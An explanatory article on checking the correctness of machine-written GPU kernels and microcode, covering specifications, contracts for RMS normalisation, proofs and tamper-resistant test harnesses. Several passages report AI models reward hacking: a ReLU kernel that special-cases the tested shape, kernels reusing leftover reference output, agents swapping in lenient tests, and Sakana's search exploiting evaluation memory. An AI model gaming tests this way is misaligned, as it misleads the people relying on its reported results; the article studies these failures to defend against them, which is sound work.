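# Checking the correctness of GPU kernels, processor code and microcode written by machines

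## What kernels and microcode are, and why machine-written versions are hard to read

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that carries out the same operation on many pieces of data at once. A function that runs on a GPU is called a kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. Kernels multiply the matrices of a neural network and normalise its intermediate values, and their speed largely determines the cost of training and running an AI model. Specialists used to write kernels by hand, but language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write many of them. These kernels are often fast and pass their tests, but they can run to thousands of lines that hardly anyone could follow. Anyone who wants to rely on them needs reasons to believe they are correct that don't depend on a person having understood the code.

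Microcode raises the same problem inside the central processor. A processor's execution units perform only elementary steps, called micro-operations. A simple instruction, such as adding two registers, translates directly into one or a few of these. For a complex instruction, such as copying a block of memory, the processor looks up and runs a stored sequence of micro-operations, called microcode. The manufacturer writes the microcode, stores it in memory on the chip and can replace some of it later with an update. Application programmers never see microcode, but every program that uses a complex instruction depends on it. Processor makers have their own methods for checking microcode, which use different models of the machine from those used for GPUs.

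### How a GPU runs a kernel

The author of a kernel writes it from the point of view of a single thread, one strand of execution among thousands. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the announcement of a set of kernel-writing tasks for language models, contains a small example, itself the work of a model, that adds two vectors a and b. Every thread computes one index,

i = (block number) × (block size) + (thread number within the block),

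and if i is smaller than the length of the vectors, the thread adds a[i] to b[i] and stores the sum. A program on the ordinary processor starts the kernel with a launch, which fixes how many threads run and how they fall into blocks. In the example a block has 256 threads, so for vectors of 128 elements one block is enough. Half of its threads then have an index past the end of the vectors, and only the comparison keeps them from writing into memory that belongs to something else.

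Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, and threads in the same warp can pass values to each other directly. Several warps make up a block, and the blocks of a launch make up the grid. Each thread has its own registers. Each block has a small, fast shared memory, whose contents are lost when the block ends. Global memory is large and slow. Every thread can access it, and its contents remain after the launch ends. Threads in the same block can wait for each other at a barrier, an instruction that no thread can pass until all of them have reached it. Leaving out a barrier can cause a data race, in which two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing orders the accesses. Threads in different blocks cannot synchronise within an ordinary launch, as Vu and Tan explain in *RACER* (2026), so a computation in which blocks need each other's results takes several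 launches. For example, a matrix multiplication may use one launch to compute partial sums and another to add them up.

Few programmers write GPU machine code directly. Most use CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of C++, or Triton, a Python-based language in which the programmer works with whole tiles of data. Compilers translate both into PTX, a virtual instruction set that stays stable across chip generations, and then translate the PTX into machine code for one generation. PTX is the lowest level that NVIDIA documents publicly, which is why much of the checking is done on PTX code. The result of such a check holds for the machine code only if the final translation is correct.

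A compiler performs each of these translations and has to preserve the program's meaning. A language model that turns a mathematical description into CUDA does a similar job, but its output comes with no such guarantee. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, by an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, describes asking three leading models to translate a C function into Python. The function adds 1 to an integer, and all three models returned the obvious line. But C leaves open what happens when the sum exceeds the largest representable integer, while Python produces a larger one. The two functions therefore differ in that case, and none of the models' answers mentioned this.

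### Rounding, and why a correct kernel can give a different answer

Computers do not do exact arithmetic on fractions or very large numbers, and this complicates every comparison between a kernel and anything else. A 32-bit floating-point number carries 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, and just beyond that only every other one. Add 1 to 2^24, and the exact result, 16,777,217, lies halfway between two representable numbers; the standard rounding rule sends it back to 16,777,216. Hence, in 32-bit arithmetic,

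(2^24 + 1) + 1 = 2^24, while 2^24 + (1 + 1) = 2^24 + 2.

Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a different sum. A simple program adds a long row of numbers from left to right, while a fast kernel splits the row among hundreds of threads and then combines their partial sums. The two results often differ in their last digits even when both programs are correct, so anyone who compares them must set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as rounding error.

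A tolerance can also hide faults. Vu and Tan found one in a normalisation routine of FlagGems, a library of Triton kernels. The routine has to recover a variance v from a stored value r = 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Since 1/r² = v + ε, the routine should subtract ε. It adds ε instead, which gives v + 2ε. The formula is wrong for every input, but on typical inputs the error is smaller than the rounding differences that a test must allow.

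### How language models came to write kernels

In early 2025, models were poor at this work. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the Stanford tasks, gave them 250 pieces of code in PyTorch, the neural network library, and asked for faster equivalents. A kernel counted as correct if its outputs agreed with PyTorch's on five random inputs. Even the best models matched PyTorch's speed with a correct kernel in under 20% of the tasks on average. DeepSeek R1 reached 36% on short sequences of operations and 2% on whole network architectures. The researchers suggest that one reason is a scarcity of examples, since CUDA made up 0.073% of a popular collection of training code. When a model could read the error messages and timings and try again, the best result on short sequences rose from 36% to 72%.

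Later systems built on that loop. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write a kernel, compile it, time it and revise it over as many as 200 turns. In their results table, the model beat torch.compile, PyTorch's optimising compiler, on 97%, 100% and 90% of the tasks at the three levels of difficulty; the abstract gives 100%, 100% and 92%. They still counted a kernel as correct if its outputs matched the reference outputs on five random inputs.

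*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to read such figures with care. The study tested kernels from seven models against a faster setting of PyTorch and added inputs that were scaled up, scaled down or negated. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. The faster baseline accounts for most of the fall, but some kernels were wrong. One was meant to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, but it returned its input unchanged. It passed because the standard test inputs contain no negative numbers, and its reported speedup was 374 times. Code that earns a good score from an evaluation without doing the task is an example of reward hacking. The models had to write each kernel in a single turn, without running it, so the 0.88 does not refute the results of agents, which can measure and correct their own work.

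By November 2026 agents were competing with the best human work. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write attention kernels for two generations of NVIDIA chips, Hopper and Blackwell. A human sent 162 messages, mostly short directives and questions, and wrote none of the code. The kernels run 1.16 and 1.46 times as fast as FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, respectively, which are the expert implementations for those chips. Compared with the fastest implementation available for each case, they run 1.10 and 1.07 times as fast. In *CompoundingKernel*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that kernels from Amazon's agents ranked first on three public boards of *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) on 11 November. That NVIDIA benchmark scores a kernel by how close its running time is to the shortest the hardware allows, so a kernel that is faster than existing software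 can still have room to improve.

Machine-written kernels have also reached companies' own systems. Anthropic told investors that month that its model Claude Mythos Preview had ported or written almost 100% of the kernels needed to run Claude on AMD's chips, in about three days. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, a footnote limits the three-day figure to prompt processing for one model. Anthropic was about to sell shares when it made the claim, which includes no speed comparison with NVIDIA's chips.

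### What optimisation does to structure

The Amazon kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and 94% of them contain PTX written directly into the source. Length alone would not make them hard to understand. People can maintain programs of millions of lines because those programs consist of named parts, each with a contract specifying what the part may assume when it starts and what it must deliver when it ends. Once a reviewer has checked a sorting routine against its contract, they can read the rest of the program without remembering how the routine sorts.

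Piecewise proofs use contracts in the same way. Suppose that part A, started when condition P holds, always ends with condition Q true, and that part B leads from Q to R. Then A followed by B leads from P to R, which logicians write as

{P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R} together give {P} A; B {R}.

Proving the claim about B requires only Q from A. Optimising a kernel tends to remove the points in the code where one could state a condition like Q.

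Fusion, the merging of several operations into one kernel, shows how. One of the Stanford tasks multiplies an input matrix x by a weight matrix W, halves the product, sums each row and scales the sums by a factor s. PyTorch does this in four steps, each with a result that someone could inspect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a single kernel in which each thread takes one row b and computes

out_b = s · Σ_h ( ½ · Σ_i x_{b,i} · W_{h,i} )

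in a double loop. It ran about three times as fast, because no intermediate result has to travel to global memory and back. But the product matrix never exists. The natural contract for the first step, that a certain region of memory now holds the product, is true at no moment of the run. A proof needs another statement in its place: after h passes of the outer loop, the running total equals half the sum of the first h entries in that row of the product. The code does not contain that statement, and the reader has to invent it. This is still a short and easy kernel. In larger ones, as Dai and colleagues point out, the fused stages also compete for the same registers and shared memory and have to agree on one division of the work among threads and one layout of the data. It is then hard to reason about one stage without the others.

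Tiling adds index arithmetic. The kernel divides the matrices into tiles, which are rectangles small enough to fit in shared memory. The threads of a block work together to load a pair of tiles, multiply them and move on to the next pair. The mathematical formula uses a row and a column, but the code uses a block, a warp, a thread, a tile and a position within the tile, usually combined into a single address.

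Hand scheduling then reorders the work. A thread that waits for memory does nothing useful, so the kernel starts loading the next tile while it is still multiplying the current one, and different warps do different jobs. In the Blackwell kernel of Oliaro and colleagues, one warp issues the matrix multiplications, two groups of warps take turns at the softmax (the step that turns scores into weights), and another group rescales the output. The code for one step of the computation is spread across several of these roles, and neighbouring lines may belong to different steps.

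*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for proving kernels correct, gives an example of what a reviewer faces, a matrix multiplication that a language model wrote in about 300 lines of PTX. Its loop is a jump back to a label, and the text has no names for tiles, iterations or running sums. Removing one barrier before the jump leaves the neighbouring lines unchanged, but a thread may then overwrite shared memory that another thread is still reading. The faulty kernel can still pass every test, because on a given chip the reads may always happen to finish first, even though the definition of PTX doesn't guarantee that order.

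A reviewer needs some knowledge that is not in the code. At one stage, the attention kernel of Oliaro and colleagues hung on eight input shapes, after the agent had already concluded that it contained no deadlock. It hung because an instruction that all threads of a warp must reach together was in a branch that only some of them took. This requirement is part of the instruction's definition and is not stated in the code around it. In *PTXBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernels with specialised PTX, models rarely use the requested instructions unless the prompt includes notes on the chip, data layouts and synchronisation. These notes run to 20,000 to 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per chip. A human reviewer presumably needs much the same information.

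Human experts use all these techniques too, and their kernels are also hard to read. Machine-written code can also keep some structure. The 10,200-line Blackwell file of Oliaro and colleagues, for example, is a family of kernels with a routing step that picks one for each kind of input. The main differences with machine-written code are that there is more of it and that there is no one to ask about it. One Amazon kernel came at the end of 270 successive versions, written by agent sessions that kept no memory of their own. No one ever had the whole design in mind, though someone could retrace the changes from an archive of the earlier versions.

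Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), doubts that lack of effort is the main reason reviewers struggle. A programmer who changes unfamiliar code without help must understand it first, or the change will fail, but a reviewer can approve a machine's change that has passed the automatic tests while wrongly believing they understand it. This argument rests on general psychology rather than measurements on kernels, though kernels seem especially prone to the problem. Qu and colleagues observe that a wrong kernel usually returns plausible numbers instead of crashing, and that their agents produce code faster than a person could audit it.

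That leaves two ways to gain confidence in a kernel. One is to judge it only by its external behaviour. The other is to rebuild a structure that the code lacks, for instance by dividing it into segments with stated meanings, and then have a machine check that the rebuilt version is equivalent to the original. Whoever writes the reconstruction can be unreliable, since a wrong one fails the check.

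### Tests, equivalence checks and proofs

All checking starts from a specification, a statement of what the code must do, set independently of the code. Here, S(x) is the result the specification requires for input x, and K(x) is the result the kernel returns.

A test runs the kernel on some inputs x₁, …, xₙ and checks that each K(xⱼ) matches S(xⱼ) within a tolerance. The expected results usually come from a reference implementation, a simple program that people already trust, and the method is then called differential testing. An equivalence check tries to establish whether the kernel and the reference agree on every permitted input. It cannot run them all, so it calculates with formulas instead of numbers, and it may end without an answer. A proof is a chain of logical steps from stated assumptions to the claim that K(x) = S(x) for every permitted x. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts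 the claim only if every step is valid. The claim may itself be an equivalence with a reference. An equivalence checker searches for the answer by a fixed procedure, whereas a person or a language model can write a proof for the proof assistant to verify.

A checker is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never accepts incorrect code. It is complete if it accepts all correct code of a stated class. Testing is neither sound nor complete. Tests accepted the ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged, and a test with too tight a tolerance will reject a correct kernel for adding numbers in a different order. Proof-based tools are sound but give up some completeness. When LARK rejects a kernel, it has only failed to certify the kernel, which may still be correct.

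A proof holds only relative to its stated assumptions. LARK's model of the GPU computes with exact real numbers and has unlimited memory, so a kernel that it certifies could still lose accuracy to rounding, or write beyond the memory that the host program has set aside, without contradicting the theorem. Zhang, Nie and colleagues leave floating-point behaviour to tests for this reason. The trust boundary is everything that a verdict depends on but the checker does not check, and a strong method with a wide trust boundary still needs weaker methods alongside it.

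The order of work follows from these limits. The specification comes first because every later check relies on it and will miss whatever it omits. The agent of Oliaro and colleagues treated its kernel as finished when it passed all 40 test scenarios. A human then asked whether those scenarios covered the way the operation is called in practice, and the kernel failed six of a fuller set of 58. Testing comes next, since it takes little effort and finds gross faults quickly, provided that the code under test cannot tamper with the test. Data races and memory errors need a separate search before anyone relies on a comparison of results, because a kernel with a race may give different results on different runs. An equivalence check can then extend the verdict from sampled inputs to all permitted ones. A machine-checked proof takes more effort, which is worthwhile where the equivalence checker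 gives no answer or where a fault would be serious. Even then, some things must be trusted without proof, including the translation to machine code and the chip itself, and the people who run the kernel have to keep monitoring its results in service.

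## Writing down what the code must do

A formula such as C = AB is not a full specification, because a kernel works on memory addresses, not matrices. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) shows a textbook CUDA kernel for this product that takes 16 lines, including the launch code. It is correct only if the matrices are already in GPU memory, their dimensions are accurate, their rows are stored without gaps between them, and the number of entries in C is a multiple of 1,024. The last condition arises because the launch code calculates the number of blocks by dividing the number of entries by 1,024 and rounding down. If C has 100 × 100 entries, only nine blocks start and the last 784 entries are never computed. None of these conditions is written in the code, so when one is violated, a reader can't tell from the code whether the kernel or its caller is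 at fault.

### The general statement of correctness

LARK, which the section on machine-checked proofs describes, works with a statement that fits any kernel. In slightly simplified notation, Zhang and colleagues require that

for all x in D and all s: In(s, x) ⟹ ( K(s)↓ and Out(K(s)) = S(x) ).

D is the set of permitted inputs, s is a state of the whole machine, including all its memory, and K(s) is the state the kernel leaves when it starts from s. The formula means that for every input x in D and every starting state s that holds x as the interface prescribes, the kernel finishes without fault and the output region then holds S(x).

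The words "every input" rule out kernels that work only for the values or sizes that someone tested. The kernel may do anything on inputs outside D, so the limits of D matter as much as the formula.

The words "every starting state" rule out kernels that rely on leftovers in memory. Martínez and Sorensen mention that language models have tricked KernelBench with a kernel that computes nothing, where the test reads memory that still holds the reference's result. The output is right from that starting state but wrong from one with other leftovers, so the statement is false for this kernel.

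The condition In(s, x) describes the interface. It specifies where each tensor is stored and in what layout, how many threads start, and that the memory regions do not overlap. This condition is part of the task definition, not the kernel. Otherwise, the kernel's author could add conditions that exclude the cases in which the kernel fails.

The arrow ↓ means that every possible run from s ends without a fault, and that all runs end in the same state. This excludes endless loops, deadlocks, misaligned accesses, and data races whose outcome depends on which thread comes first. Out then reads the result from the region set aside for it, so a correct result written elsewhere does not count.

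The formula still permits stray writes, even to the kernel's own inputs, because Out covers only the output region. A contract can prevent this by requiring that K(s) and s agree at every address outside a permitted set W. Kuiper, the verified GPU language that Martínez and Sorensen use, does this with permissions. In its version of the textbook kernel, each thread may read A and B and may write a single cell of C. For rounded arithmetic, which LARK leaves to tests, the equals sign in the formula has to become "equal within a stated tolerance". The section on test inputs discusses how large that tolerance should be.

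### A contract for RMS normalisation

RMS normalisation, a common step in language models, rescales each row of a matrix so that its root mean square is about 1, and then multiplies entry i by a learned weight g_i:

y_i = g_i · x_i / sqrt( (x_1² + … + x_n²)/n + e ).

Benchmarks already use a simple form of contract for such operations. A task definition in *FlashInfer-Bench* (2026) lists the input and output tensors with their number types, marks each dimension as fixed or variable, and uses a PyTorch function to define what the operation computes. *SOL-ExecBench*, whose tasks include RMS normalisation, extends that format. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes a fuller contract with eight parts: an identifier, the operations covered, the conditions on inputs, the required relation between output and reference, the tolerance, the reference itself, a procedure for measuring conformance,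 and the pattern that lets an engineer recognise a violation.

The table gives the conditions for a 16-bit version of RMS normalisation. The particular values are only an example.

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Shapes | x and y have B rows of n numbers and g has n numbers, with B ≥ 1 and 1 ≤ n ≤ 16,384; for any other shape the kernel reports an error |
| Number types | x, g and y are 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose largest value is 65,504; all intermediate steps use 32 bits, with one rounding to 16 bits at the end |
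| Layout | the numbers of a row are adjacent; rows start r numbers apart, where r is an argument, at least n and a multiple of 8; x, g and y do not overlap |
| Constant e | 10⁻⁶, added to the mean inside the root |
| Special values (for finite g) | a not-a-number value (NaN) in a row makes the whole output row NaN; in a row without NaN, an infinity makes its own output NaN and turns the outputs of finite entries into zero |
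| Writes | only the B × n numbers of y change |
| Initial contents | y and any scratch memory may hold anything at the start |
| Repeatability | the same input gives the same bits on every run with the same GPU and software |

If the specification leaves out any line, some faulty kernel will pass. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) shows how often this happens. Its audit ran ten further checks on 2,638 model-written Triton kernels that a public collection had already accepted. Each percentage below is a share of the kernels to which that check applied.

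Without the clause on shapes, a kernel can process 256 numbers at a time and skip the remainder, which gives correct results for n = 4,096 but not for n = 5,000. In the audit, 18.1% of kernels failed when the shape changed. A kernel that handles only one size is acceptable if the contract requires no others, and the KernelBench tasks of Ouyang and colleagues fix the exact input tensors. Requiring an error message for unsupported sizes is then even more important. Veit's example contract for FlashAttention-3 allows row widths of 64, 128 and 256 and requires an error for any other, so that a width of 96 cannot silently produce wrong numbers.

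A kernel can also give wrong results because of the number types it uses. Suppose every number in a row is 300 and the kernel squares in 16 bits. The square, 90,000, exceeds the format's largest finite value, 65,504, so it becomes infinity, and the division returns 0 instead of g_i. Tests with inputs near 1 miss this overflow. Shah and Shrestha found that 13.8% of kernels kept their running total in 16 bits where the reference uses 32. A short description such as "FP8" (8-bit) attention kernel does not fully specify the result either. Veit lists four kernels that fit this description, and their results agree only to about one part in a hundred.

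The layout clause rules out a kernel that assumes r = n. Such a kernel works on a matrix stored by itself, but reads the wrong numbers when the rows are part of a wider matrix.

The constant e is easy to get wrong because it rarely has a visible effect on the output. In an ordinary row, with a mean square near 1, it changes the result by half a millionth, far less than 16-bit rounding does, so a kernel that omits it passes tests on such rows. But if every x_i is 0.001, the mean square is 10⁻⁶, the same as e, and the correct output is about 0.71 g_i, while the faulty kernel returns g_i. On a row of zeros, the faulty kernel divides zero by zero.

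The most contentious clause covers special values, and the measured error rate depends heavily on whether it is included. In the audit, 34.2% of kernels failed the check on special values, typically by returning an ordinary number where the reference returns NaN or infinity. Some failed the other way, such as an RMS normalisation kernel that returned NaN for a finite input of 10⁶. Shah and Shrestha report that 39.5% of all the kernels are wrong in ways that no tolerance would allow, but only 8.7% are without this check. They concede that a kernel's author may never have meant to support such inputs, but argue that a replacement for a PyTorch module must do what the module does. That is right for a drop-in replacement, especially in training, where a NaN is often the only sign that something went wrong earlier. For a kernel whose inputs are known to be finite, a contract could reasonably omit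 the clause.

The remaining clauses cover how the kernel uses memory and whether its results are the same on every run. A kernel that uses x as scratch space returns the right y but spoils the next operation that reads x. A kernel that adds partial sums to a scratch buffer without clearing it first will pass on its first launch if the test supplied zeros, then give a wrong result on its second. And if threads add their partial sums to a common total in order of arrival, the last digits can change from run to run while the result stays within the tolerance. In the audit, 4.9% of kernels failed the repeatability check. Some users will prefer speed to repeatability. Veit cites a measurement in which enforcing repeatability reduced FlashAttention-3's throughput by up to 37.9% in the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients.

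### Which standard to compare with

The contract also needs a source for S(x). Most benchmarks use a PyTorch module, which is short, runs immediately and is usually the program that the kernel will replace. But a PyTorch module also rounds, and its documentation may not specify the order or precision. Martínez and Sorensen ran their textbook kernel on a task in which every output is a sum of about a million products. Its result differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5, and KernelBench's test rejected it. With Kahan summation, which carries the rounding error of each addition into the next, the difference fell to about 0.03. Kahan summation comes close to the exact sum, so PyTorch was presumably more accurate than the textbook kernel, but the kernel still implemented the right function.

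They also replayed five Triton matrix multiplications that failed the same test. By default, Triton shortens the 32-bit inputs of a matrix product to 10 fractional bits on recent NVIDIA chips. All five passed with full precision switched on. Both settings are defensible, so the specification needs a clause on number types to establish which one is correct.

A double-precision (64-bit) version of the formula helps in such disputes because it shows which of two 32-bit results is further off. Shah and Shrestha judged one of their own kernels this way. However, the 64-bit version is slow and behaves differently for extreme values. For example, the square of 10²⁰ overflows in 32 bits but not in 64, so the contract must specify whether infinity is the expected result in that case.

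An older kernel can also serve as the standard. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) presents a benchmark built from operations in live services. The benchmark's PyTorch references are rewritten versions of the production kernels, validated against the originals. Such a standard preserves behaviour that the surrounding system depends on, but it also preserves faults. One FlagGems routine adds ε instead of subtracting it, and every later kernel would need the same wrong sign to meet a specification derived from that routine. For microcode, the standard is the manual for the processor's instruction set.

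Finally, a model can draft the reference. LARK needs a definition of each PyTorch module in Lean, and agents help write these definitions. Zhang and colleagues keep this work separate from the kernels and test each definition against the module on random inputs. No proof covers the definition, so it is part of the trust boundary.

Any of these references can be wrong, and not only in the last digits. Veit cites a comparison of five hardware platforms by Wen and colleagues that found a faulty operator on the NVIDIA chip used as the baseline. Shah and Shrestha's checker found that one of their own kernels accepted tensors with mismatched dimensions, and they had to add the missing check to both the kernel and the reference. In LARK, the definition of an instruction that computes 2^x used e^x instead, and the researchers found the error only when they compared the definition with a real GPU.

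Comparing the kernel with the reference cannot reveal an error they share, so the reference needs a separate check. This check could use a known property of the operation. For example, when every g_i is 1 and e is negligible, the mean square of an RMS-normalised row must be 1, whatever the input.

### Who writes it, and how it can fail

When one model writes both the kernel and the specification, it can misread the request and make the same mistake in both, so the kernel passes the check despite being wrong. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) tested this with ten programming tasks, each containing a planted contradiction. Three models wrote code along with 18 to 745 tests per program. The code violated the request every time, which was hard to avoid given the contradictions, but it also passed its own tests every time, so the tests never exposed the violations.

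Whoever writes a specification has a motive to weaken it if they benefit when the code passes. The agents that wrote Kuiper kernels for Martínez and Sorensen at first produced "phony" solutions that called the PyTorch reference, or replaced the official test with a more lenient one. Martínez and Sorensen still let agents write specifications. They report that weak ones are uncommon if the instructions are clear, and a person reviews each kernel before accepting it. This review is practical because specifications are short and many kernels can share one. LARK is stricter because the task fixes the theorem before the kernel exists, and an agent supplies only the proof.

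Proving code correct against a bad specification is worth nothing, and the worst specification is an empty one, whose premises can never all be true. Suppose the RMS contract required x and y to lie in separate regions, and another line required the kernel to write y over x. No state satisfies both, so In(s, x) is always false, the implication is always true, and every kernel counts as correct, including one that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues guard against this by proving that LARK's premises can be satisfied for every permitted input. They also cite audits of Lean benchmarks that found such empty theorems, along with missing hypotheses and simplified problems.

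A specification can also be empty only in the cases that matter. When one of the models in Shashank's study formalised the requirements for a hardware queue, it turned the rule that nobody may add to a full queue into an assumption. The assumption can be satisfied, so a simple consistency check passes, but two of the model's properties were empty. The equivalent for RMS normalisation would be to assume that n is a multiple of 256 when callers use other lengths.

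Other specifications have content but describe the wrong function, and Shashank measured how often this happens. For each of four hardware designs, two instances of Claude Sonnet translated written requirements into formal properties without seeing the design or each other's work. All 98 translations were well-formed, but only 44 matched the intended meaning. The others got timing windows or conditions wrong, or resolved a conflict differently. A prover then checked the properties on faulty designs. In 56 of the 244 cases (23%) where a design violated a requirement, the proofs certified the requirement as satisfied.

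Comparing independent translations helped considerably, and all 45 disagreements between the two models pointed to real errors. When Shashank accepted a requirement only if both translations meant the same in the context of all the other requirements, and those were proved too, no violation got through. But on the correct designs this rule accepted only 31 of 104 translations, against 92 without any comparison, and a person would have to check the rest. Agreement was weaker evidence than disagreement, since a looser version of the rule certified five violations, and in four of them both models had made the same mistake. The study has a single author and covers small hardware designs and only Claude models, so the rates for GPU kernels could be quite different.

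A specification can be tested before anyone uses it. Veit requires every contract to come with one kernel that meets it and one that passes simple tests but violates it. A contract that rejects the good kernel is too strict or contradicts itself, and one that accepts the bad kernel, as an empty contract would, is too weak. Shah and Shrestha keep nineteen deliberately broken kernels, including one that returns its input and one that works for only a single shape. Their checker must reject all nineteen and accept the correct reference. The RMS contract could be tested the same way with the faulty kernels described above, one for each line of the table.

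## Building a test harness that the generated code cannot deceive

A test harness is the program that launches a kernel on chosen inputs, compares its output with the reference output and measures its running time. A contract like the one for RMS normalisation only helps if the harness applies it to results the kernel actually computed. This is hard to ensure with generated code because the kernel usually comes with Python code that sets it up and launches it, and in a simple harness that code runs in the same process as the test and uses the same GPU memory.

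### Why selection finds the gaps in a test

When a programmer forgets the last few entries of an array, the mistake doesn't depend on how the program will be tested. A test may miss it, but only by chance, and the mistake rarely makes the program seem better than it is. If a test catches 95% of such mistakes, a wrong program passes one time in twenty, so a pass is fairly good evidence that the program is correct.

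This reasoning fails when a search produces the code. Suppose a model writes N candidates, a script keeps the fastest one that passes, and each candidate has a small chance p of being wrong in a way the test misses. The chance that at least one such candidate turns up is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each candidate independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and still passing the test, the chance that at least one such candidate gets through is 0.5% with five candidates and 63% with a thousand. The search then tends to select that candidate, because code that skips part of the computation usually runs faster. The selected kernel may well be wrong, even if the test rejects almost all wrong code.

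Training also raises p itself. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a model with a reward of 1 plus the speedup for a kernel that passes and 0 for one that fails. A correct kernel that is as fast as PyTorch earns 2. The ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged had a reported speedup of 374, so it would earn 375, and training would make similar code more likely. Liu and colleagues cap the speedup at 3, which lowers that reward to 4. The cap limits the damage from a gap in the test, but 4 is still twice what the correct kernel earns.

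*KernelBench-Verified* reports that GPT-5.5's ReLU code returns the input unchanged if it measures exactly 4,096 by 393,216, the size used in the test, and calls a proper ReLU kernel for any other size. Testing more sizes would therefore not expose the fault, as it would with many ordinary bugs. The paper calls the behaviour deliberate, and the prompt did contain the function that generates the test inputs. Whoever builds the harness does not need to settle the question of intent, because a search will also promote an accidental mistake that looks fast.

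### The known failures and their defences

Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the lab's original benchmark tasks and tests, gives the fullest short account of how generated code deceives tests. It lists the tricks that the benchmark's users had met most often.

Some submissions contain no kernel of their own and call PyTorch or NVIDIA's matrix library cuBLAS instead, while others contain a kernel that is never called. Both kinds produce correct output, so they pass a test that compares outputs even though no generated kernel has been tested. The defence is to record what the GPU executes. Liu and colleagues log every Triton kernel at launch and reject a submission if none runs. They check PyTorch's training and evaluation modes because one model had written code that skipped the real computation in one of them. *KernelGenBench* (2026) adds a second run with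 the kernel replaced by a function that does nothing. If the output stays the same, the kernel did not contribute to it.

The list also includes the empty kernel that passes because the reference's result is still in memory. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on a model trained to write CUDA, reports a milder case where a kernel computed part of the output correctly and the rest came from the reference's leftover result. The fix was to run the kernel under test before the reference.

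Timings can be wrong because a GPU works asynchronously. A launch puts work into a queue, called a stream, and returns before the GPU has finished. If the harness stops the clock too early, or times one stream while the work runs on another, it misses nearly all of the work, so it has to wait until every stream on the device is idle before stopping the clock. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids the problem by running each kernel inside a complete system for serving language models. Work on a hidden stream then either delays the tokens that users receive, which the benchmark measures, or finishes too late and makes the answers wrong. This is a strong check on speed but probably a weaker one on correctness, since a small numerical error may not change any answer.

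When test inputs are predictable, generated code can skip any computation they make unnecessary. Varying the inputs in ways the generator can't foresee guards against this. KernelBench v0.1 can draw inputs from a mixture of distributions, some with extreme values and some strictly positive, but the user has to switch this option on.

Some benchmark tasks are defective because their output is the same for every input. The softmax of n numbers always sums to 1, for example, so its mean is always 1/n, and a kernel that returns that constant is correct. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had removed 43 KernelBench tasks with this or similar defects. The Stanford group repaired most of the defective tasks and replaced only those it could not fix. Zhang and colleagues later ran every reference with three random seeds on four kinds of input, looked for outputs that never changed, and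 found three tasks whose output is always zero. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, reaching speedups of 34, 71 and 235 times. No test could reject those kernels, so Zhang and colleagues dropped the tasks.

One check needs no knowledge of the trick. A kernel can't finish faster than the hardware can do the arithmetic or move the data, so

time ≥ max( operations / peak operations per second, bytes moved / peak bytes per second ).

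KernelBench v0.1 calculates the shortest plausible time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on NVIDIA's H100. The product takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At the H100's peak rate of 990 trillion per second, that is 0.138 milliseconds. Reading both matrices and writing the result once takes about 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic sets the limit. A reported time of 0.1 milliseconds must therefore be wrong unless the kernel uses a method that needs fewer operations. Real kernels never use the hardware perfectly, so even a time close to the limit is suspicious. But code that skips a tenth of the work and runs slightly faster than PyTorch will pass this check.

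Very short running times also distort measurements. Dozens of the original tasks finished within microseconds, and at that scale launching the kernel can take longer than the computation. The revision enlarged these tasks so that the measured time reflects the kernel's own work. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

### Two speedups that did not hold up

On 20 February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that translated KernelBench's PyTorch code into CUDA and then improved it by evolutionary search. Language models proposed variants, the harness tested and timed them, and good ones went into later prompts. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 on those tasks and speedups above 50 for a few operations. Sakana also released more than 17,000 kernels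 that it described as verified.

Outsiders could not reproduce the speedups. Four days later, an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quoted a correction in which the company said the search had found a way to exploit memory in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let kernels avoid the correctness check altogether. Nobody had asked the system to cheat, but it found the exploit by searching long enough for high scores. The newsletter Import AI (2025) mentions a Twitter user who had examined some of the kernels.

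In September 2025, Sakana's researchers ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got a mean speedup of 3.13x, which fell to 1.49x when they left out the tasks with exploitable loopholes (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x. These means are for a different system, so they don't correct February's medians, but they suggest that loopholes can account for much of a high average. The group's replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting values and estimates its running time in more than one way.

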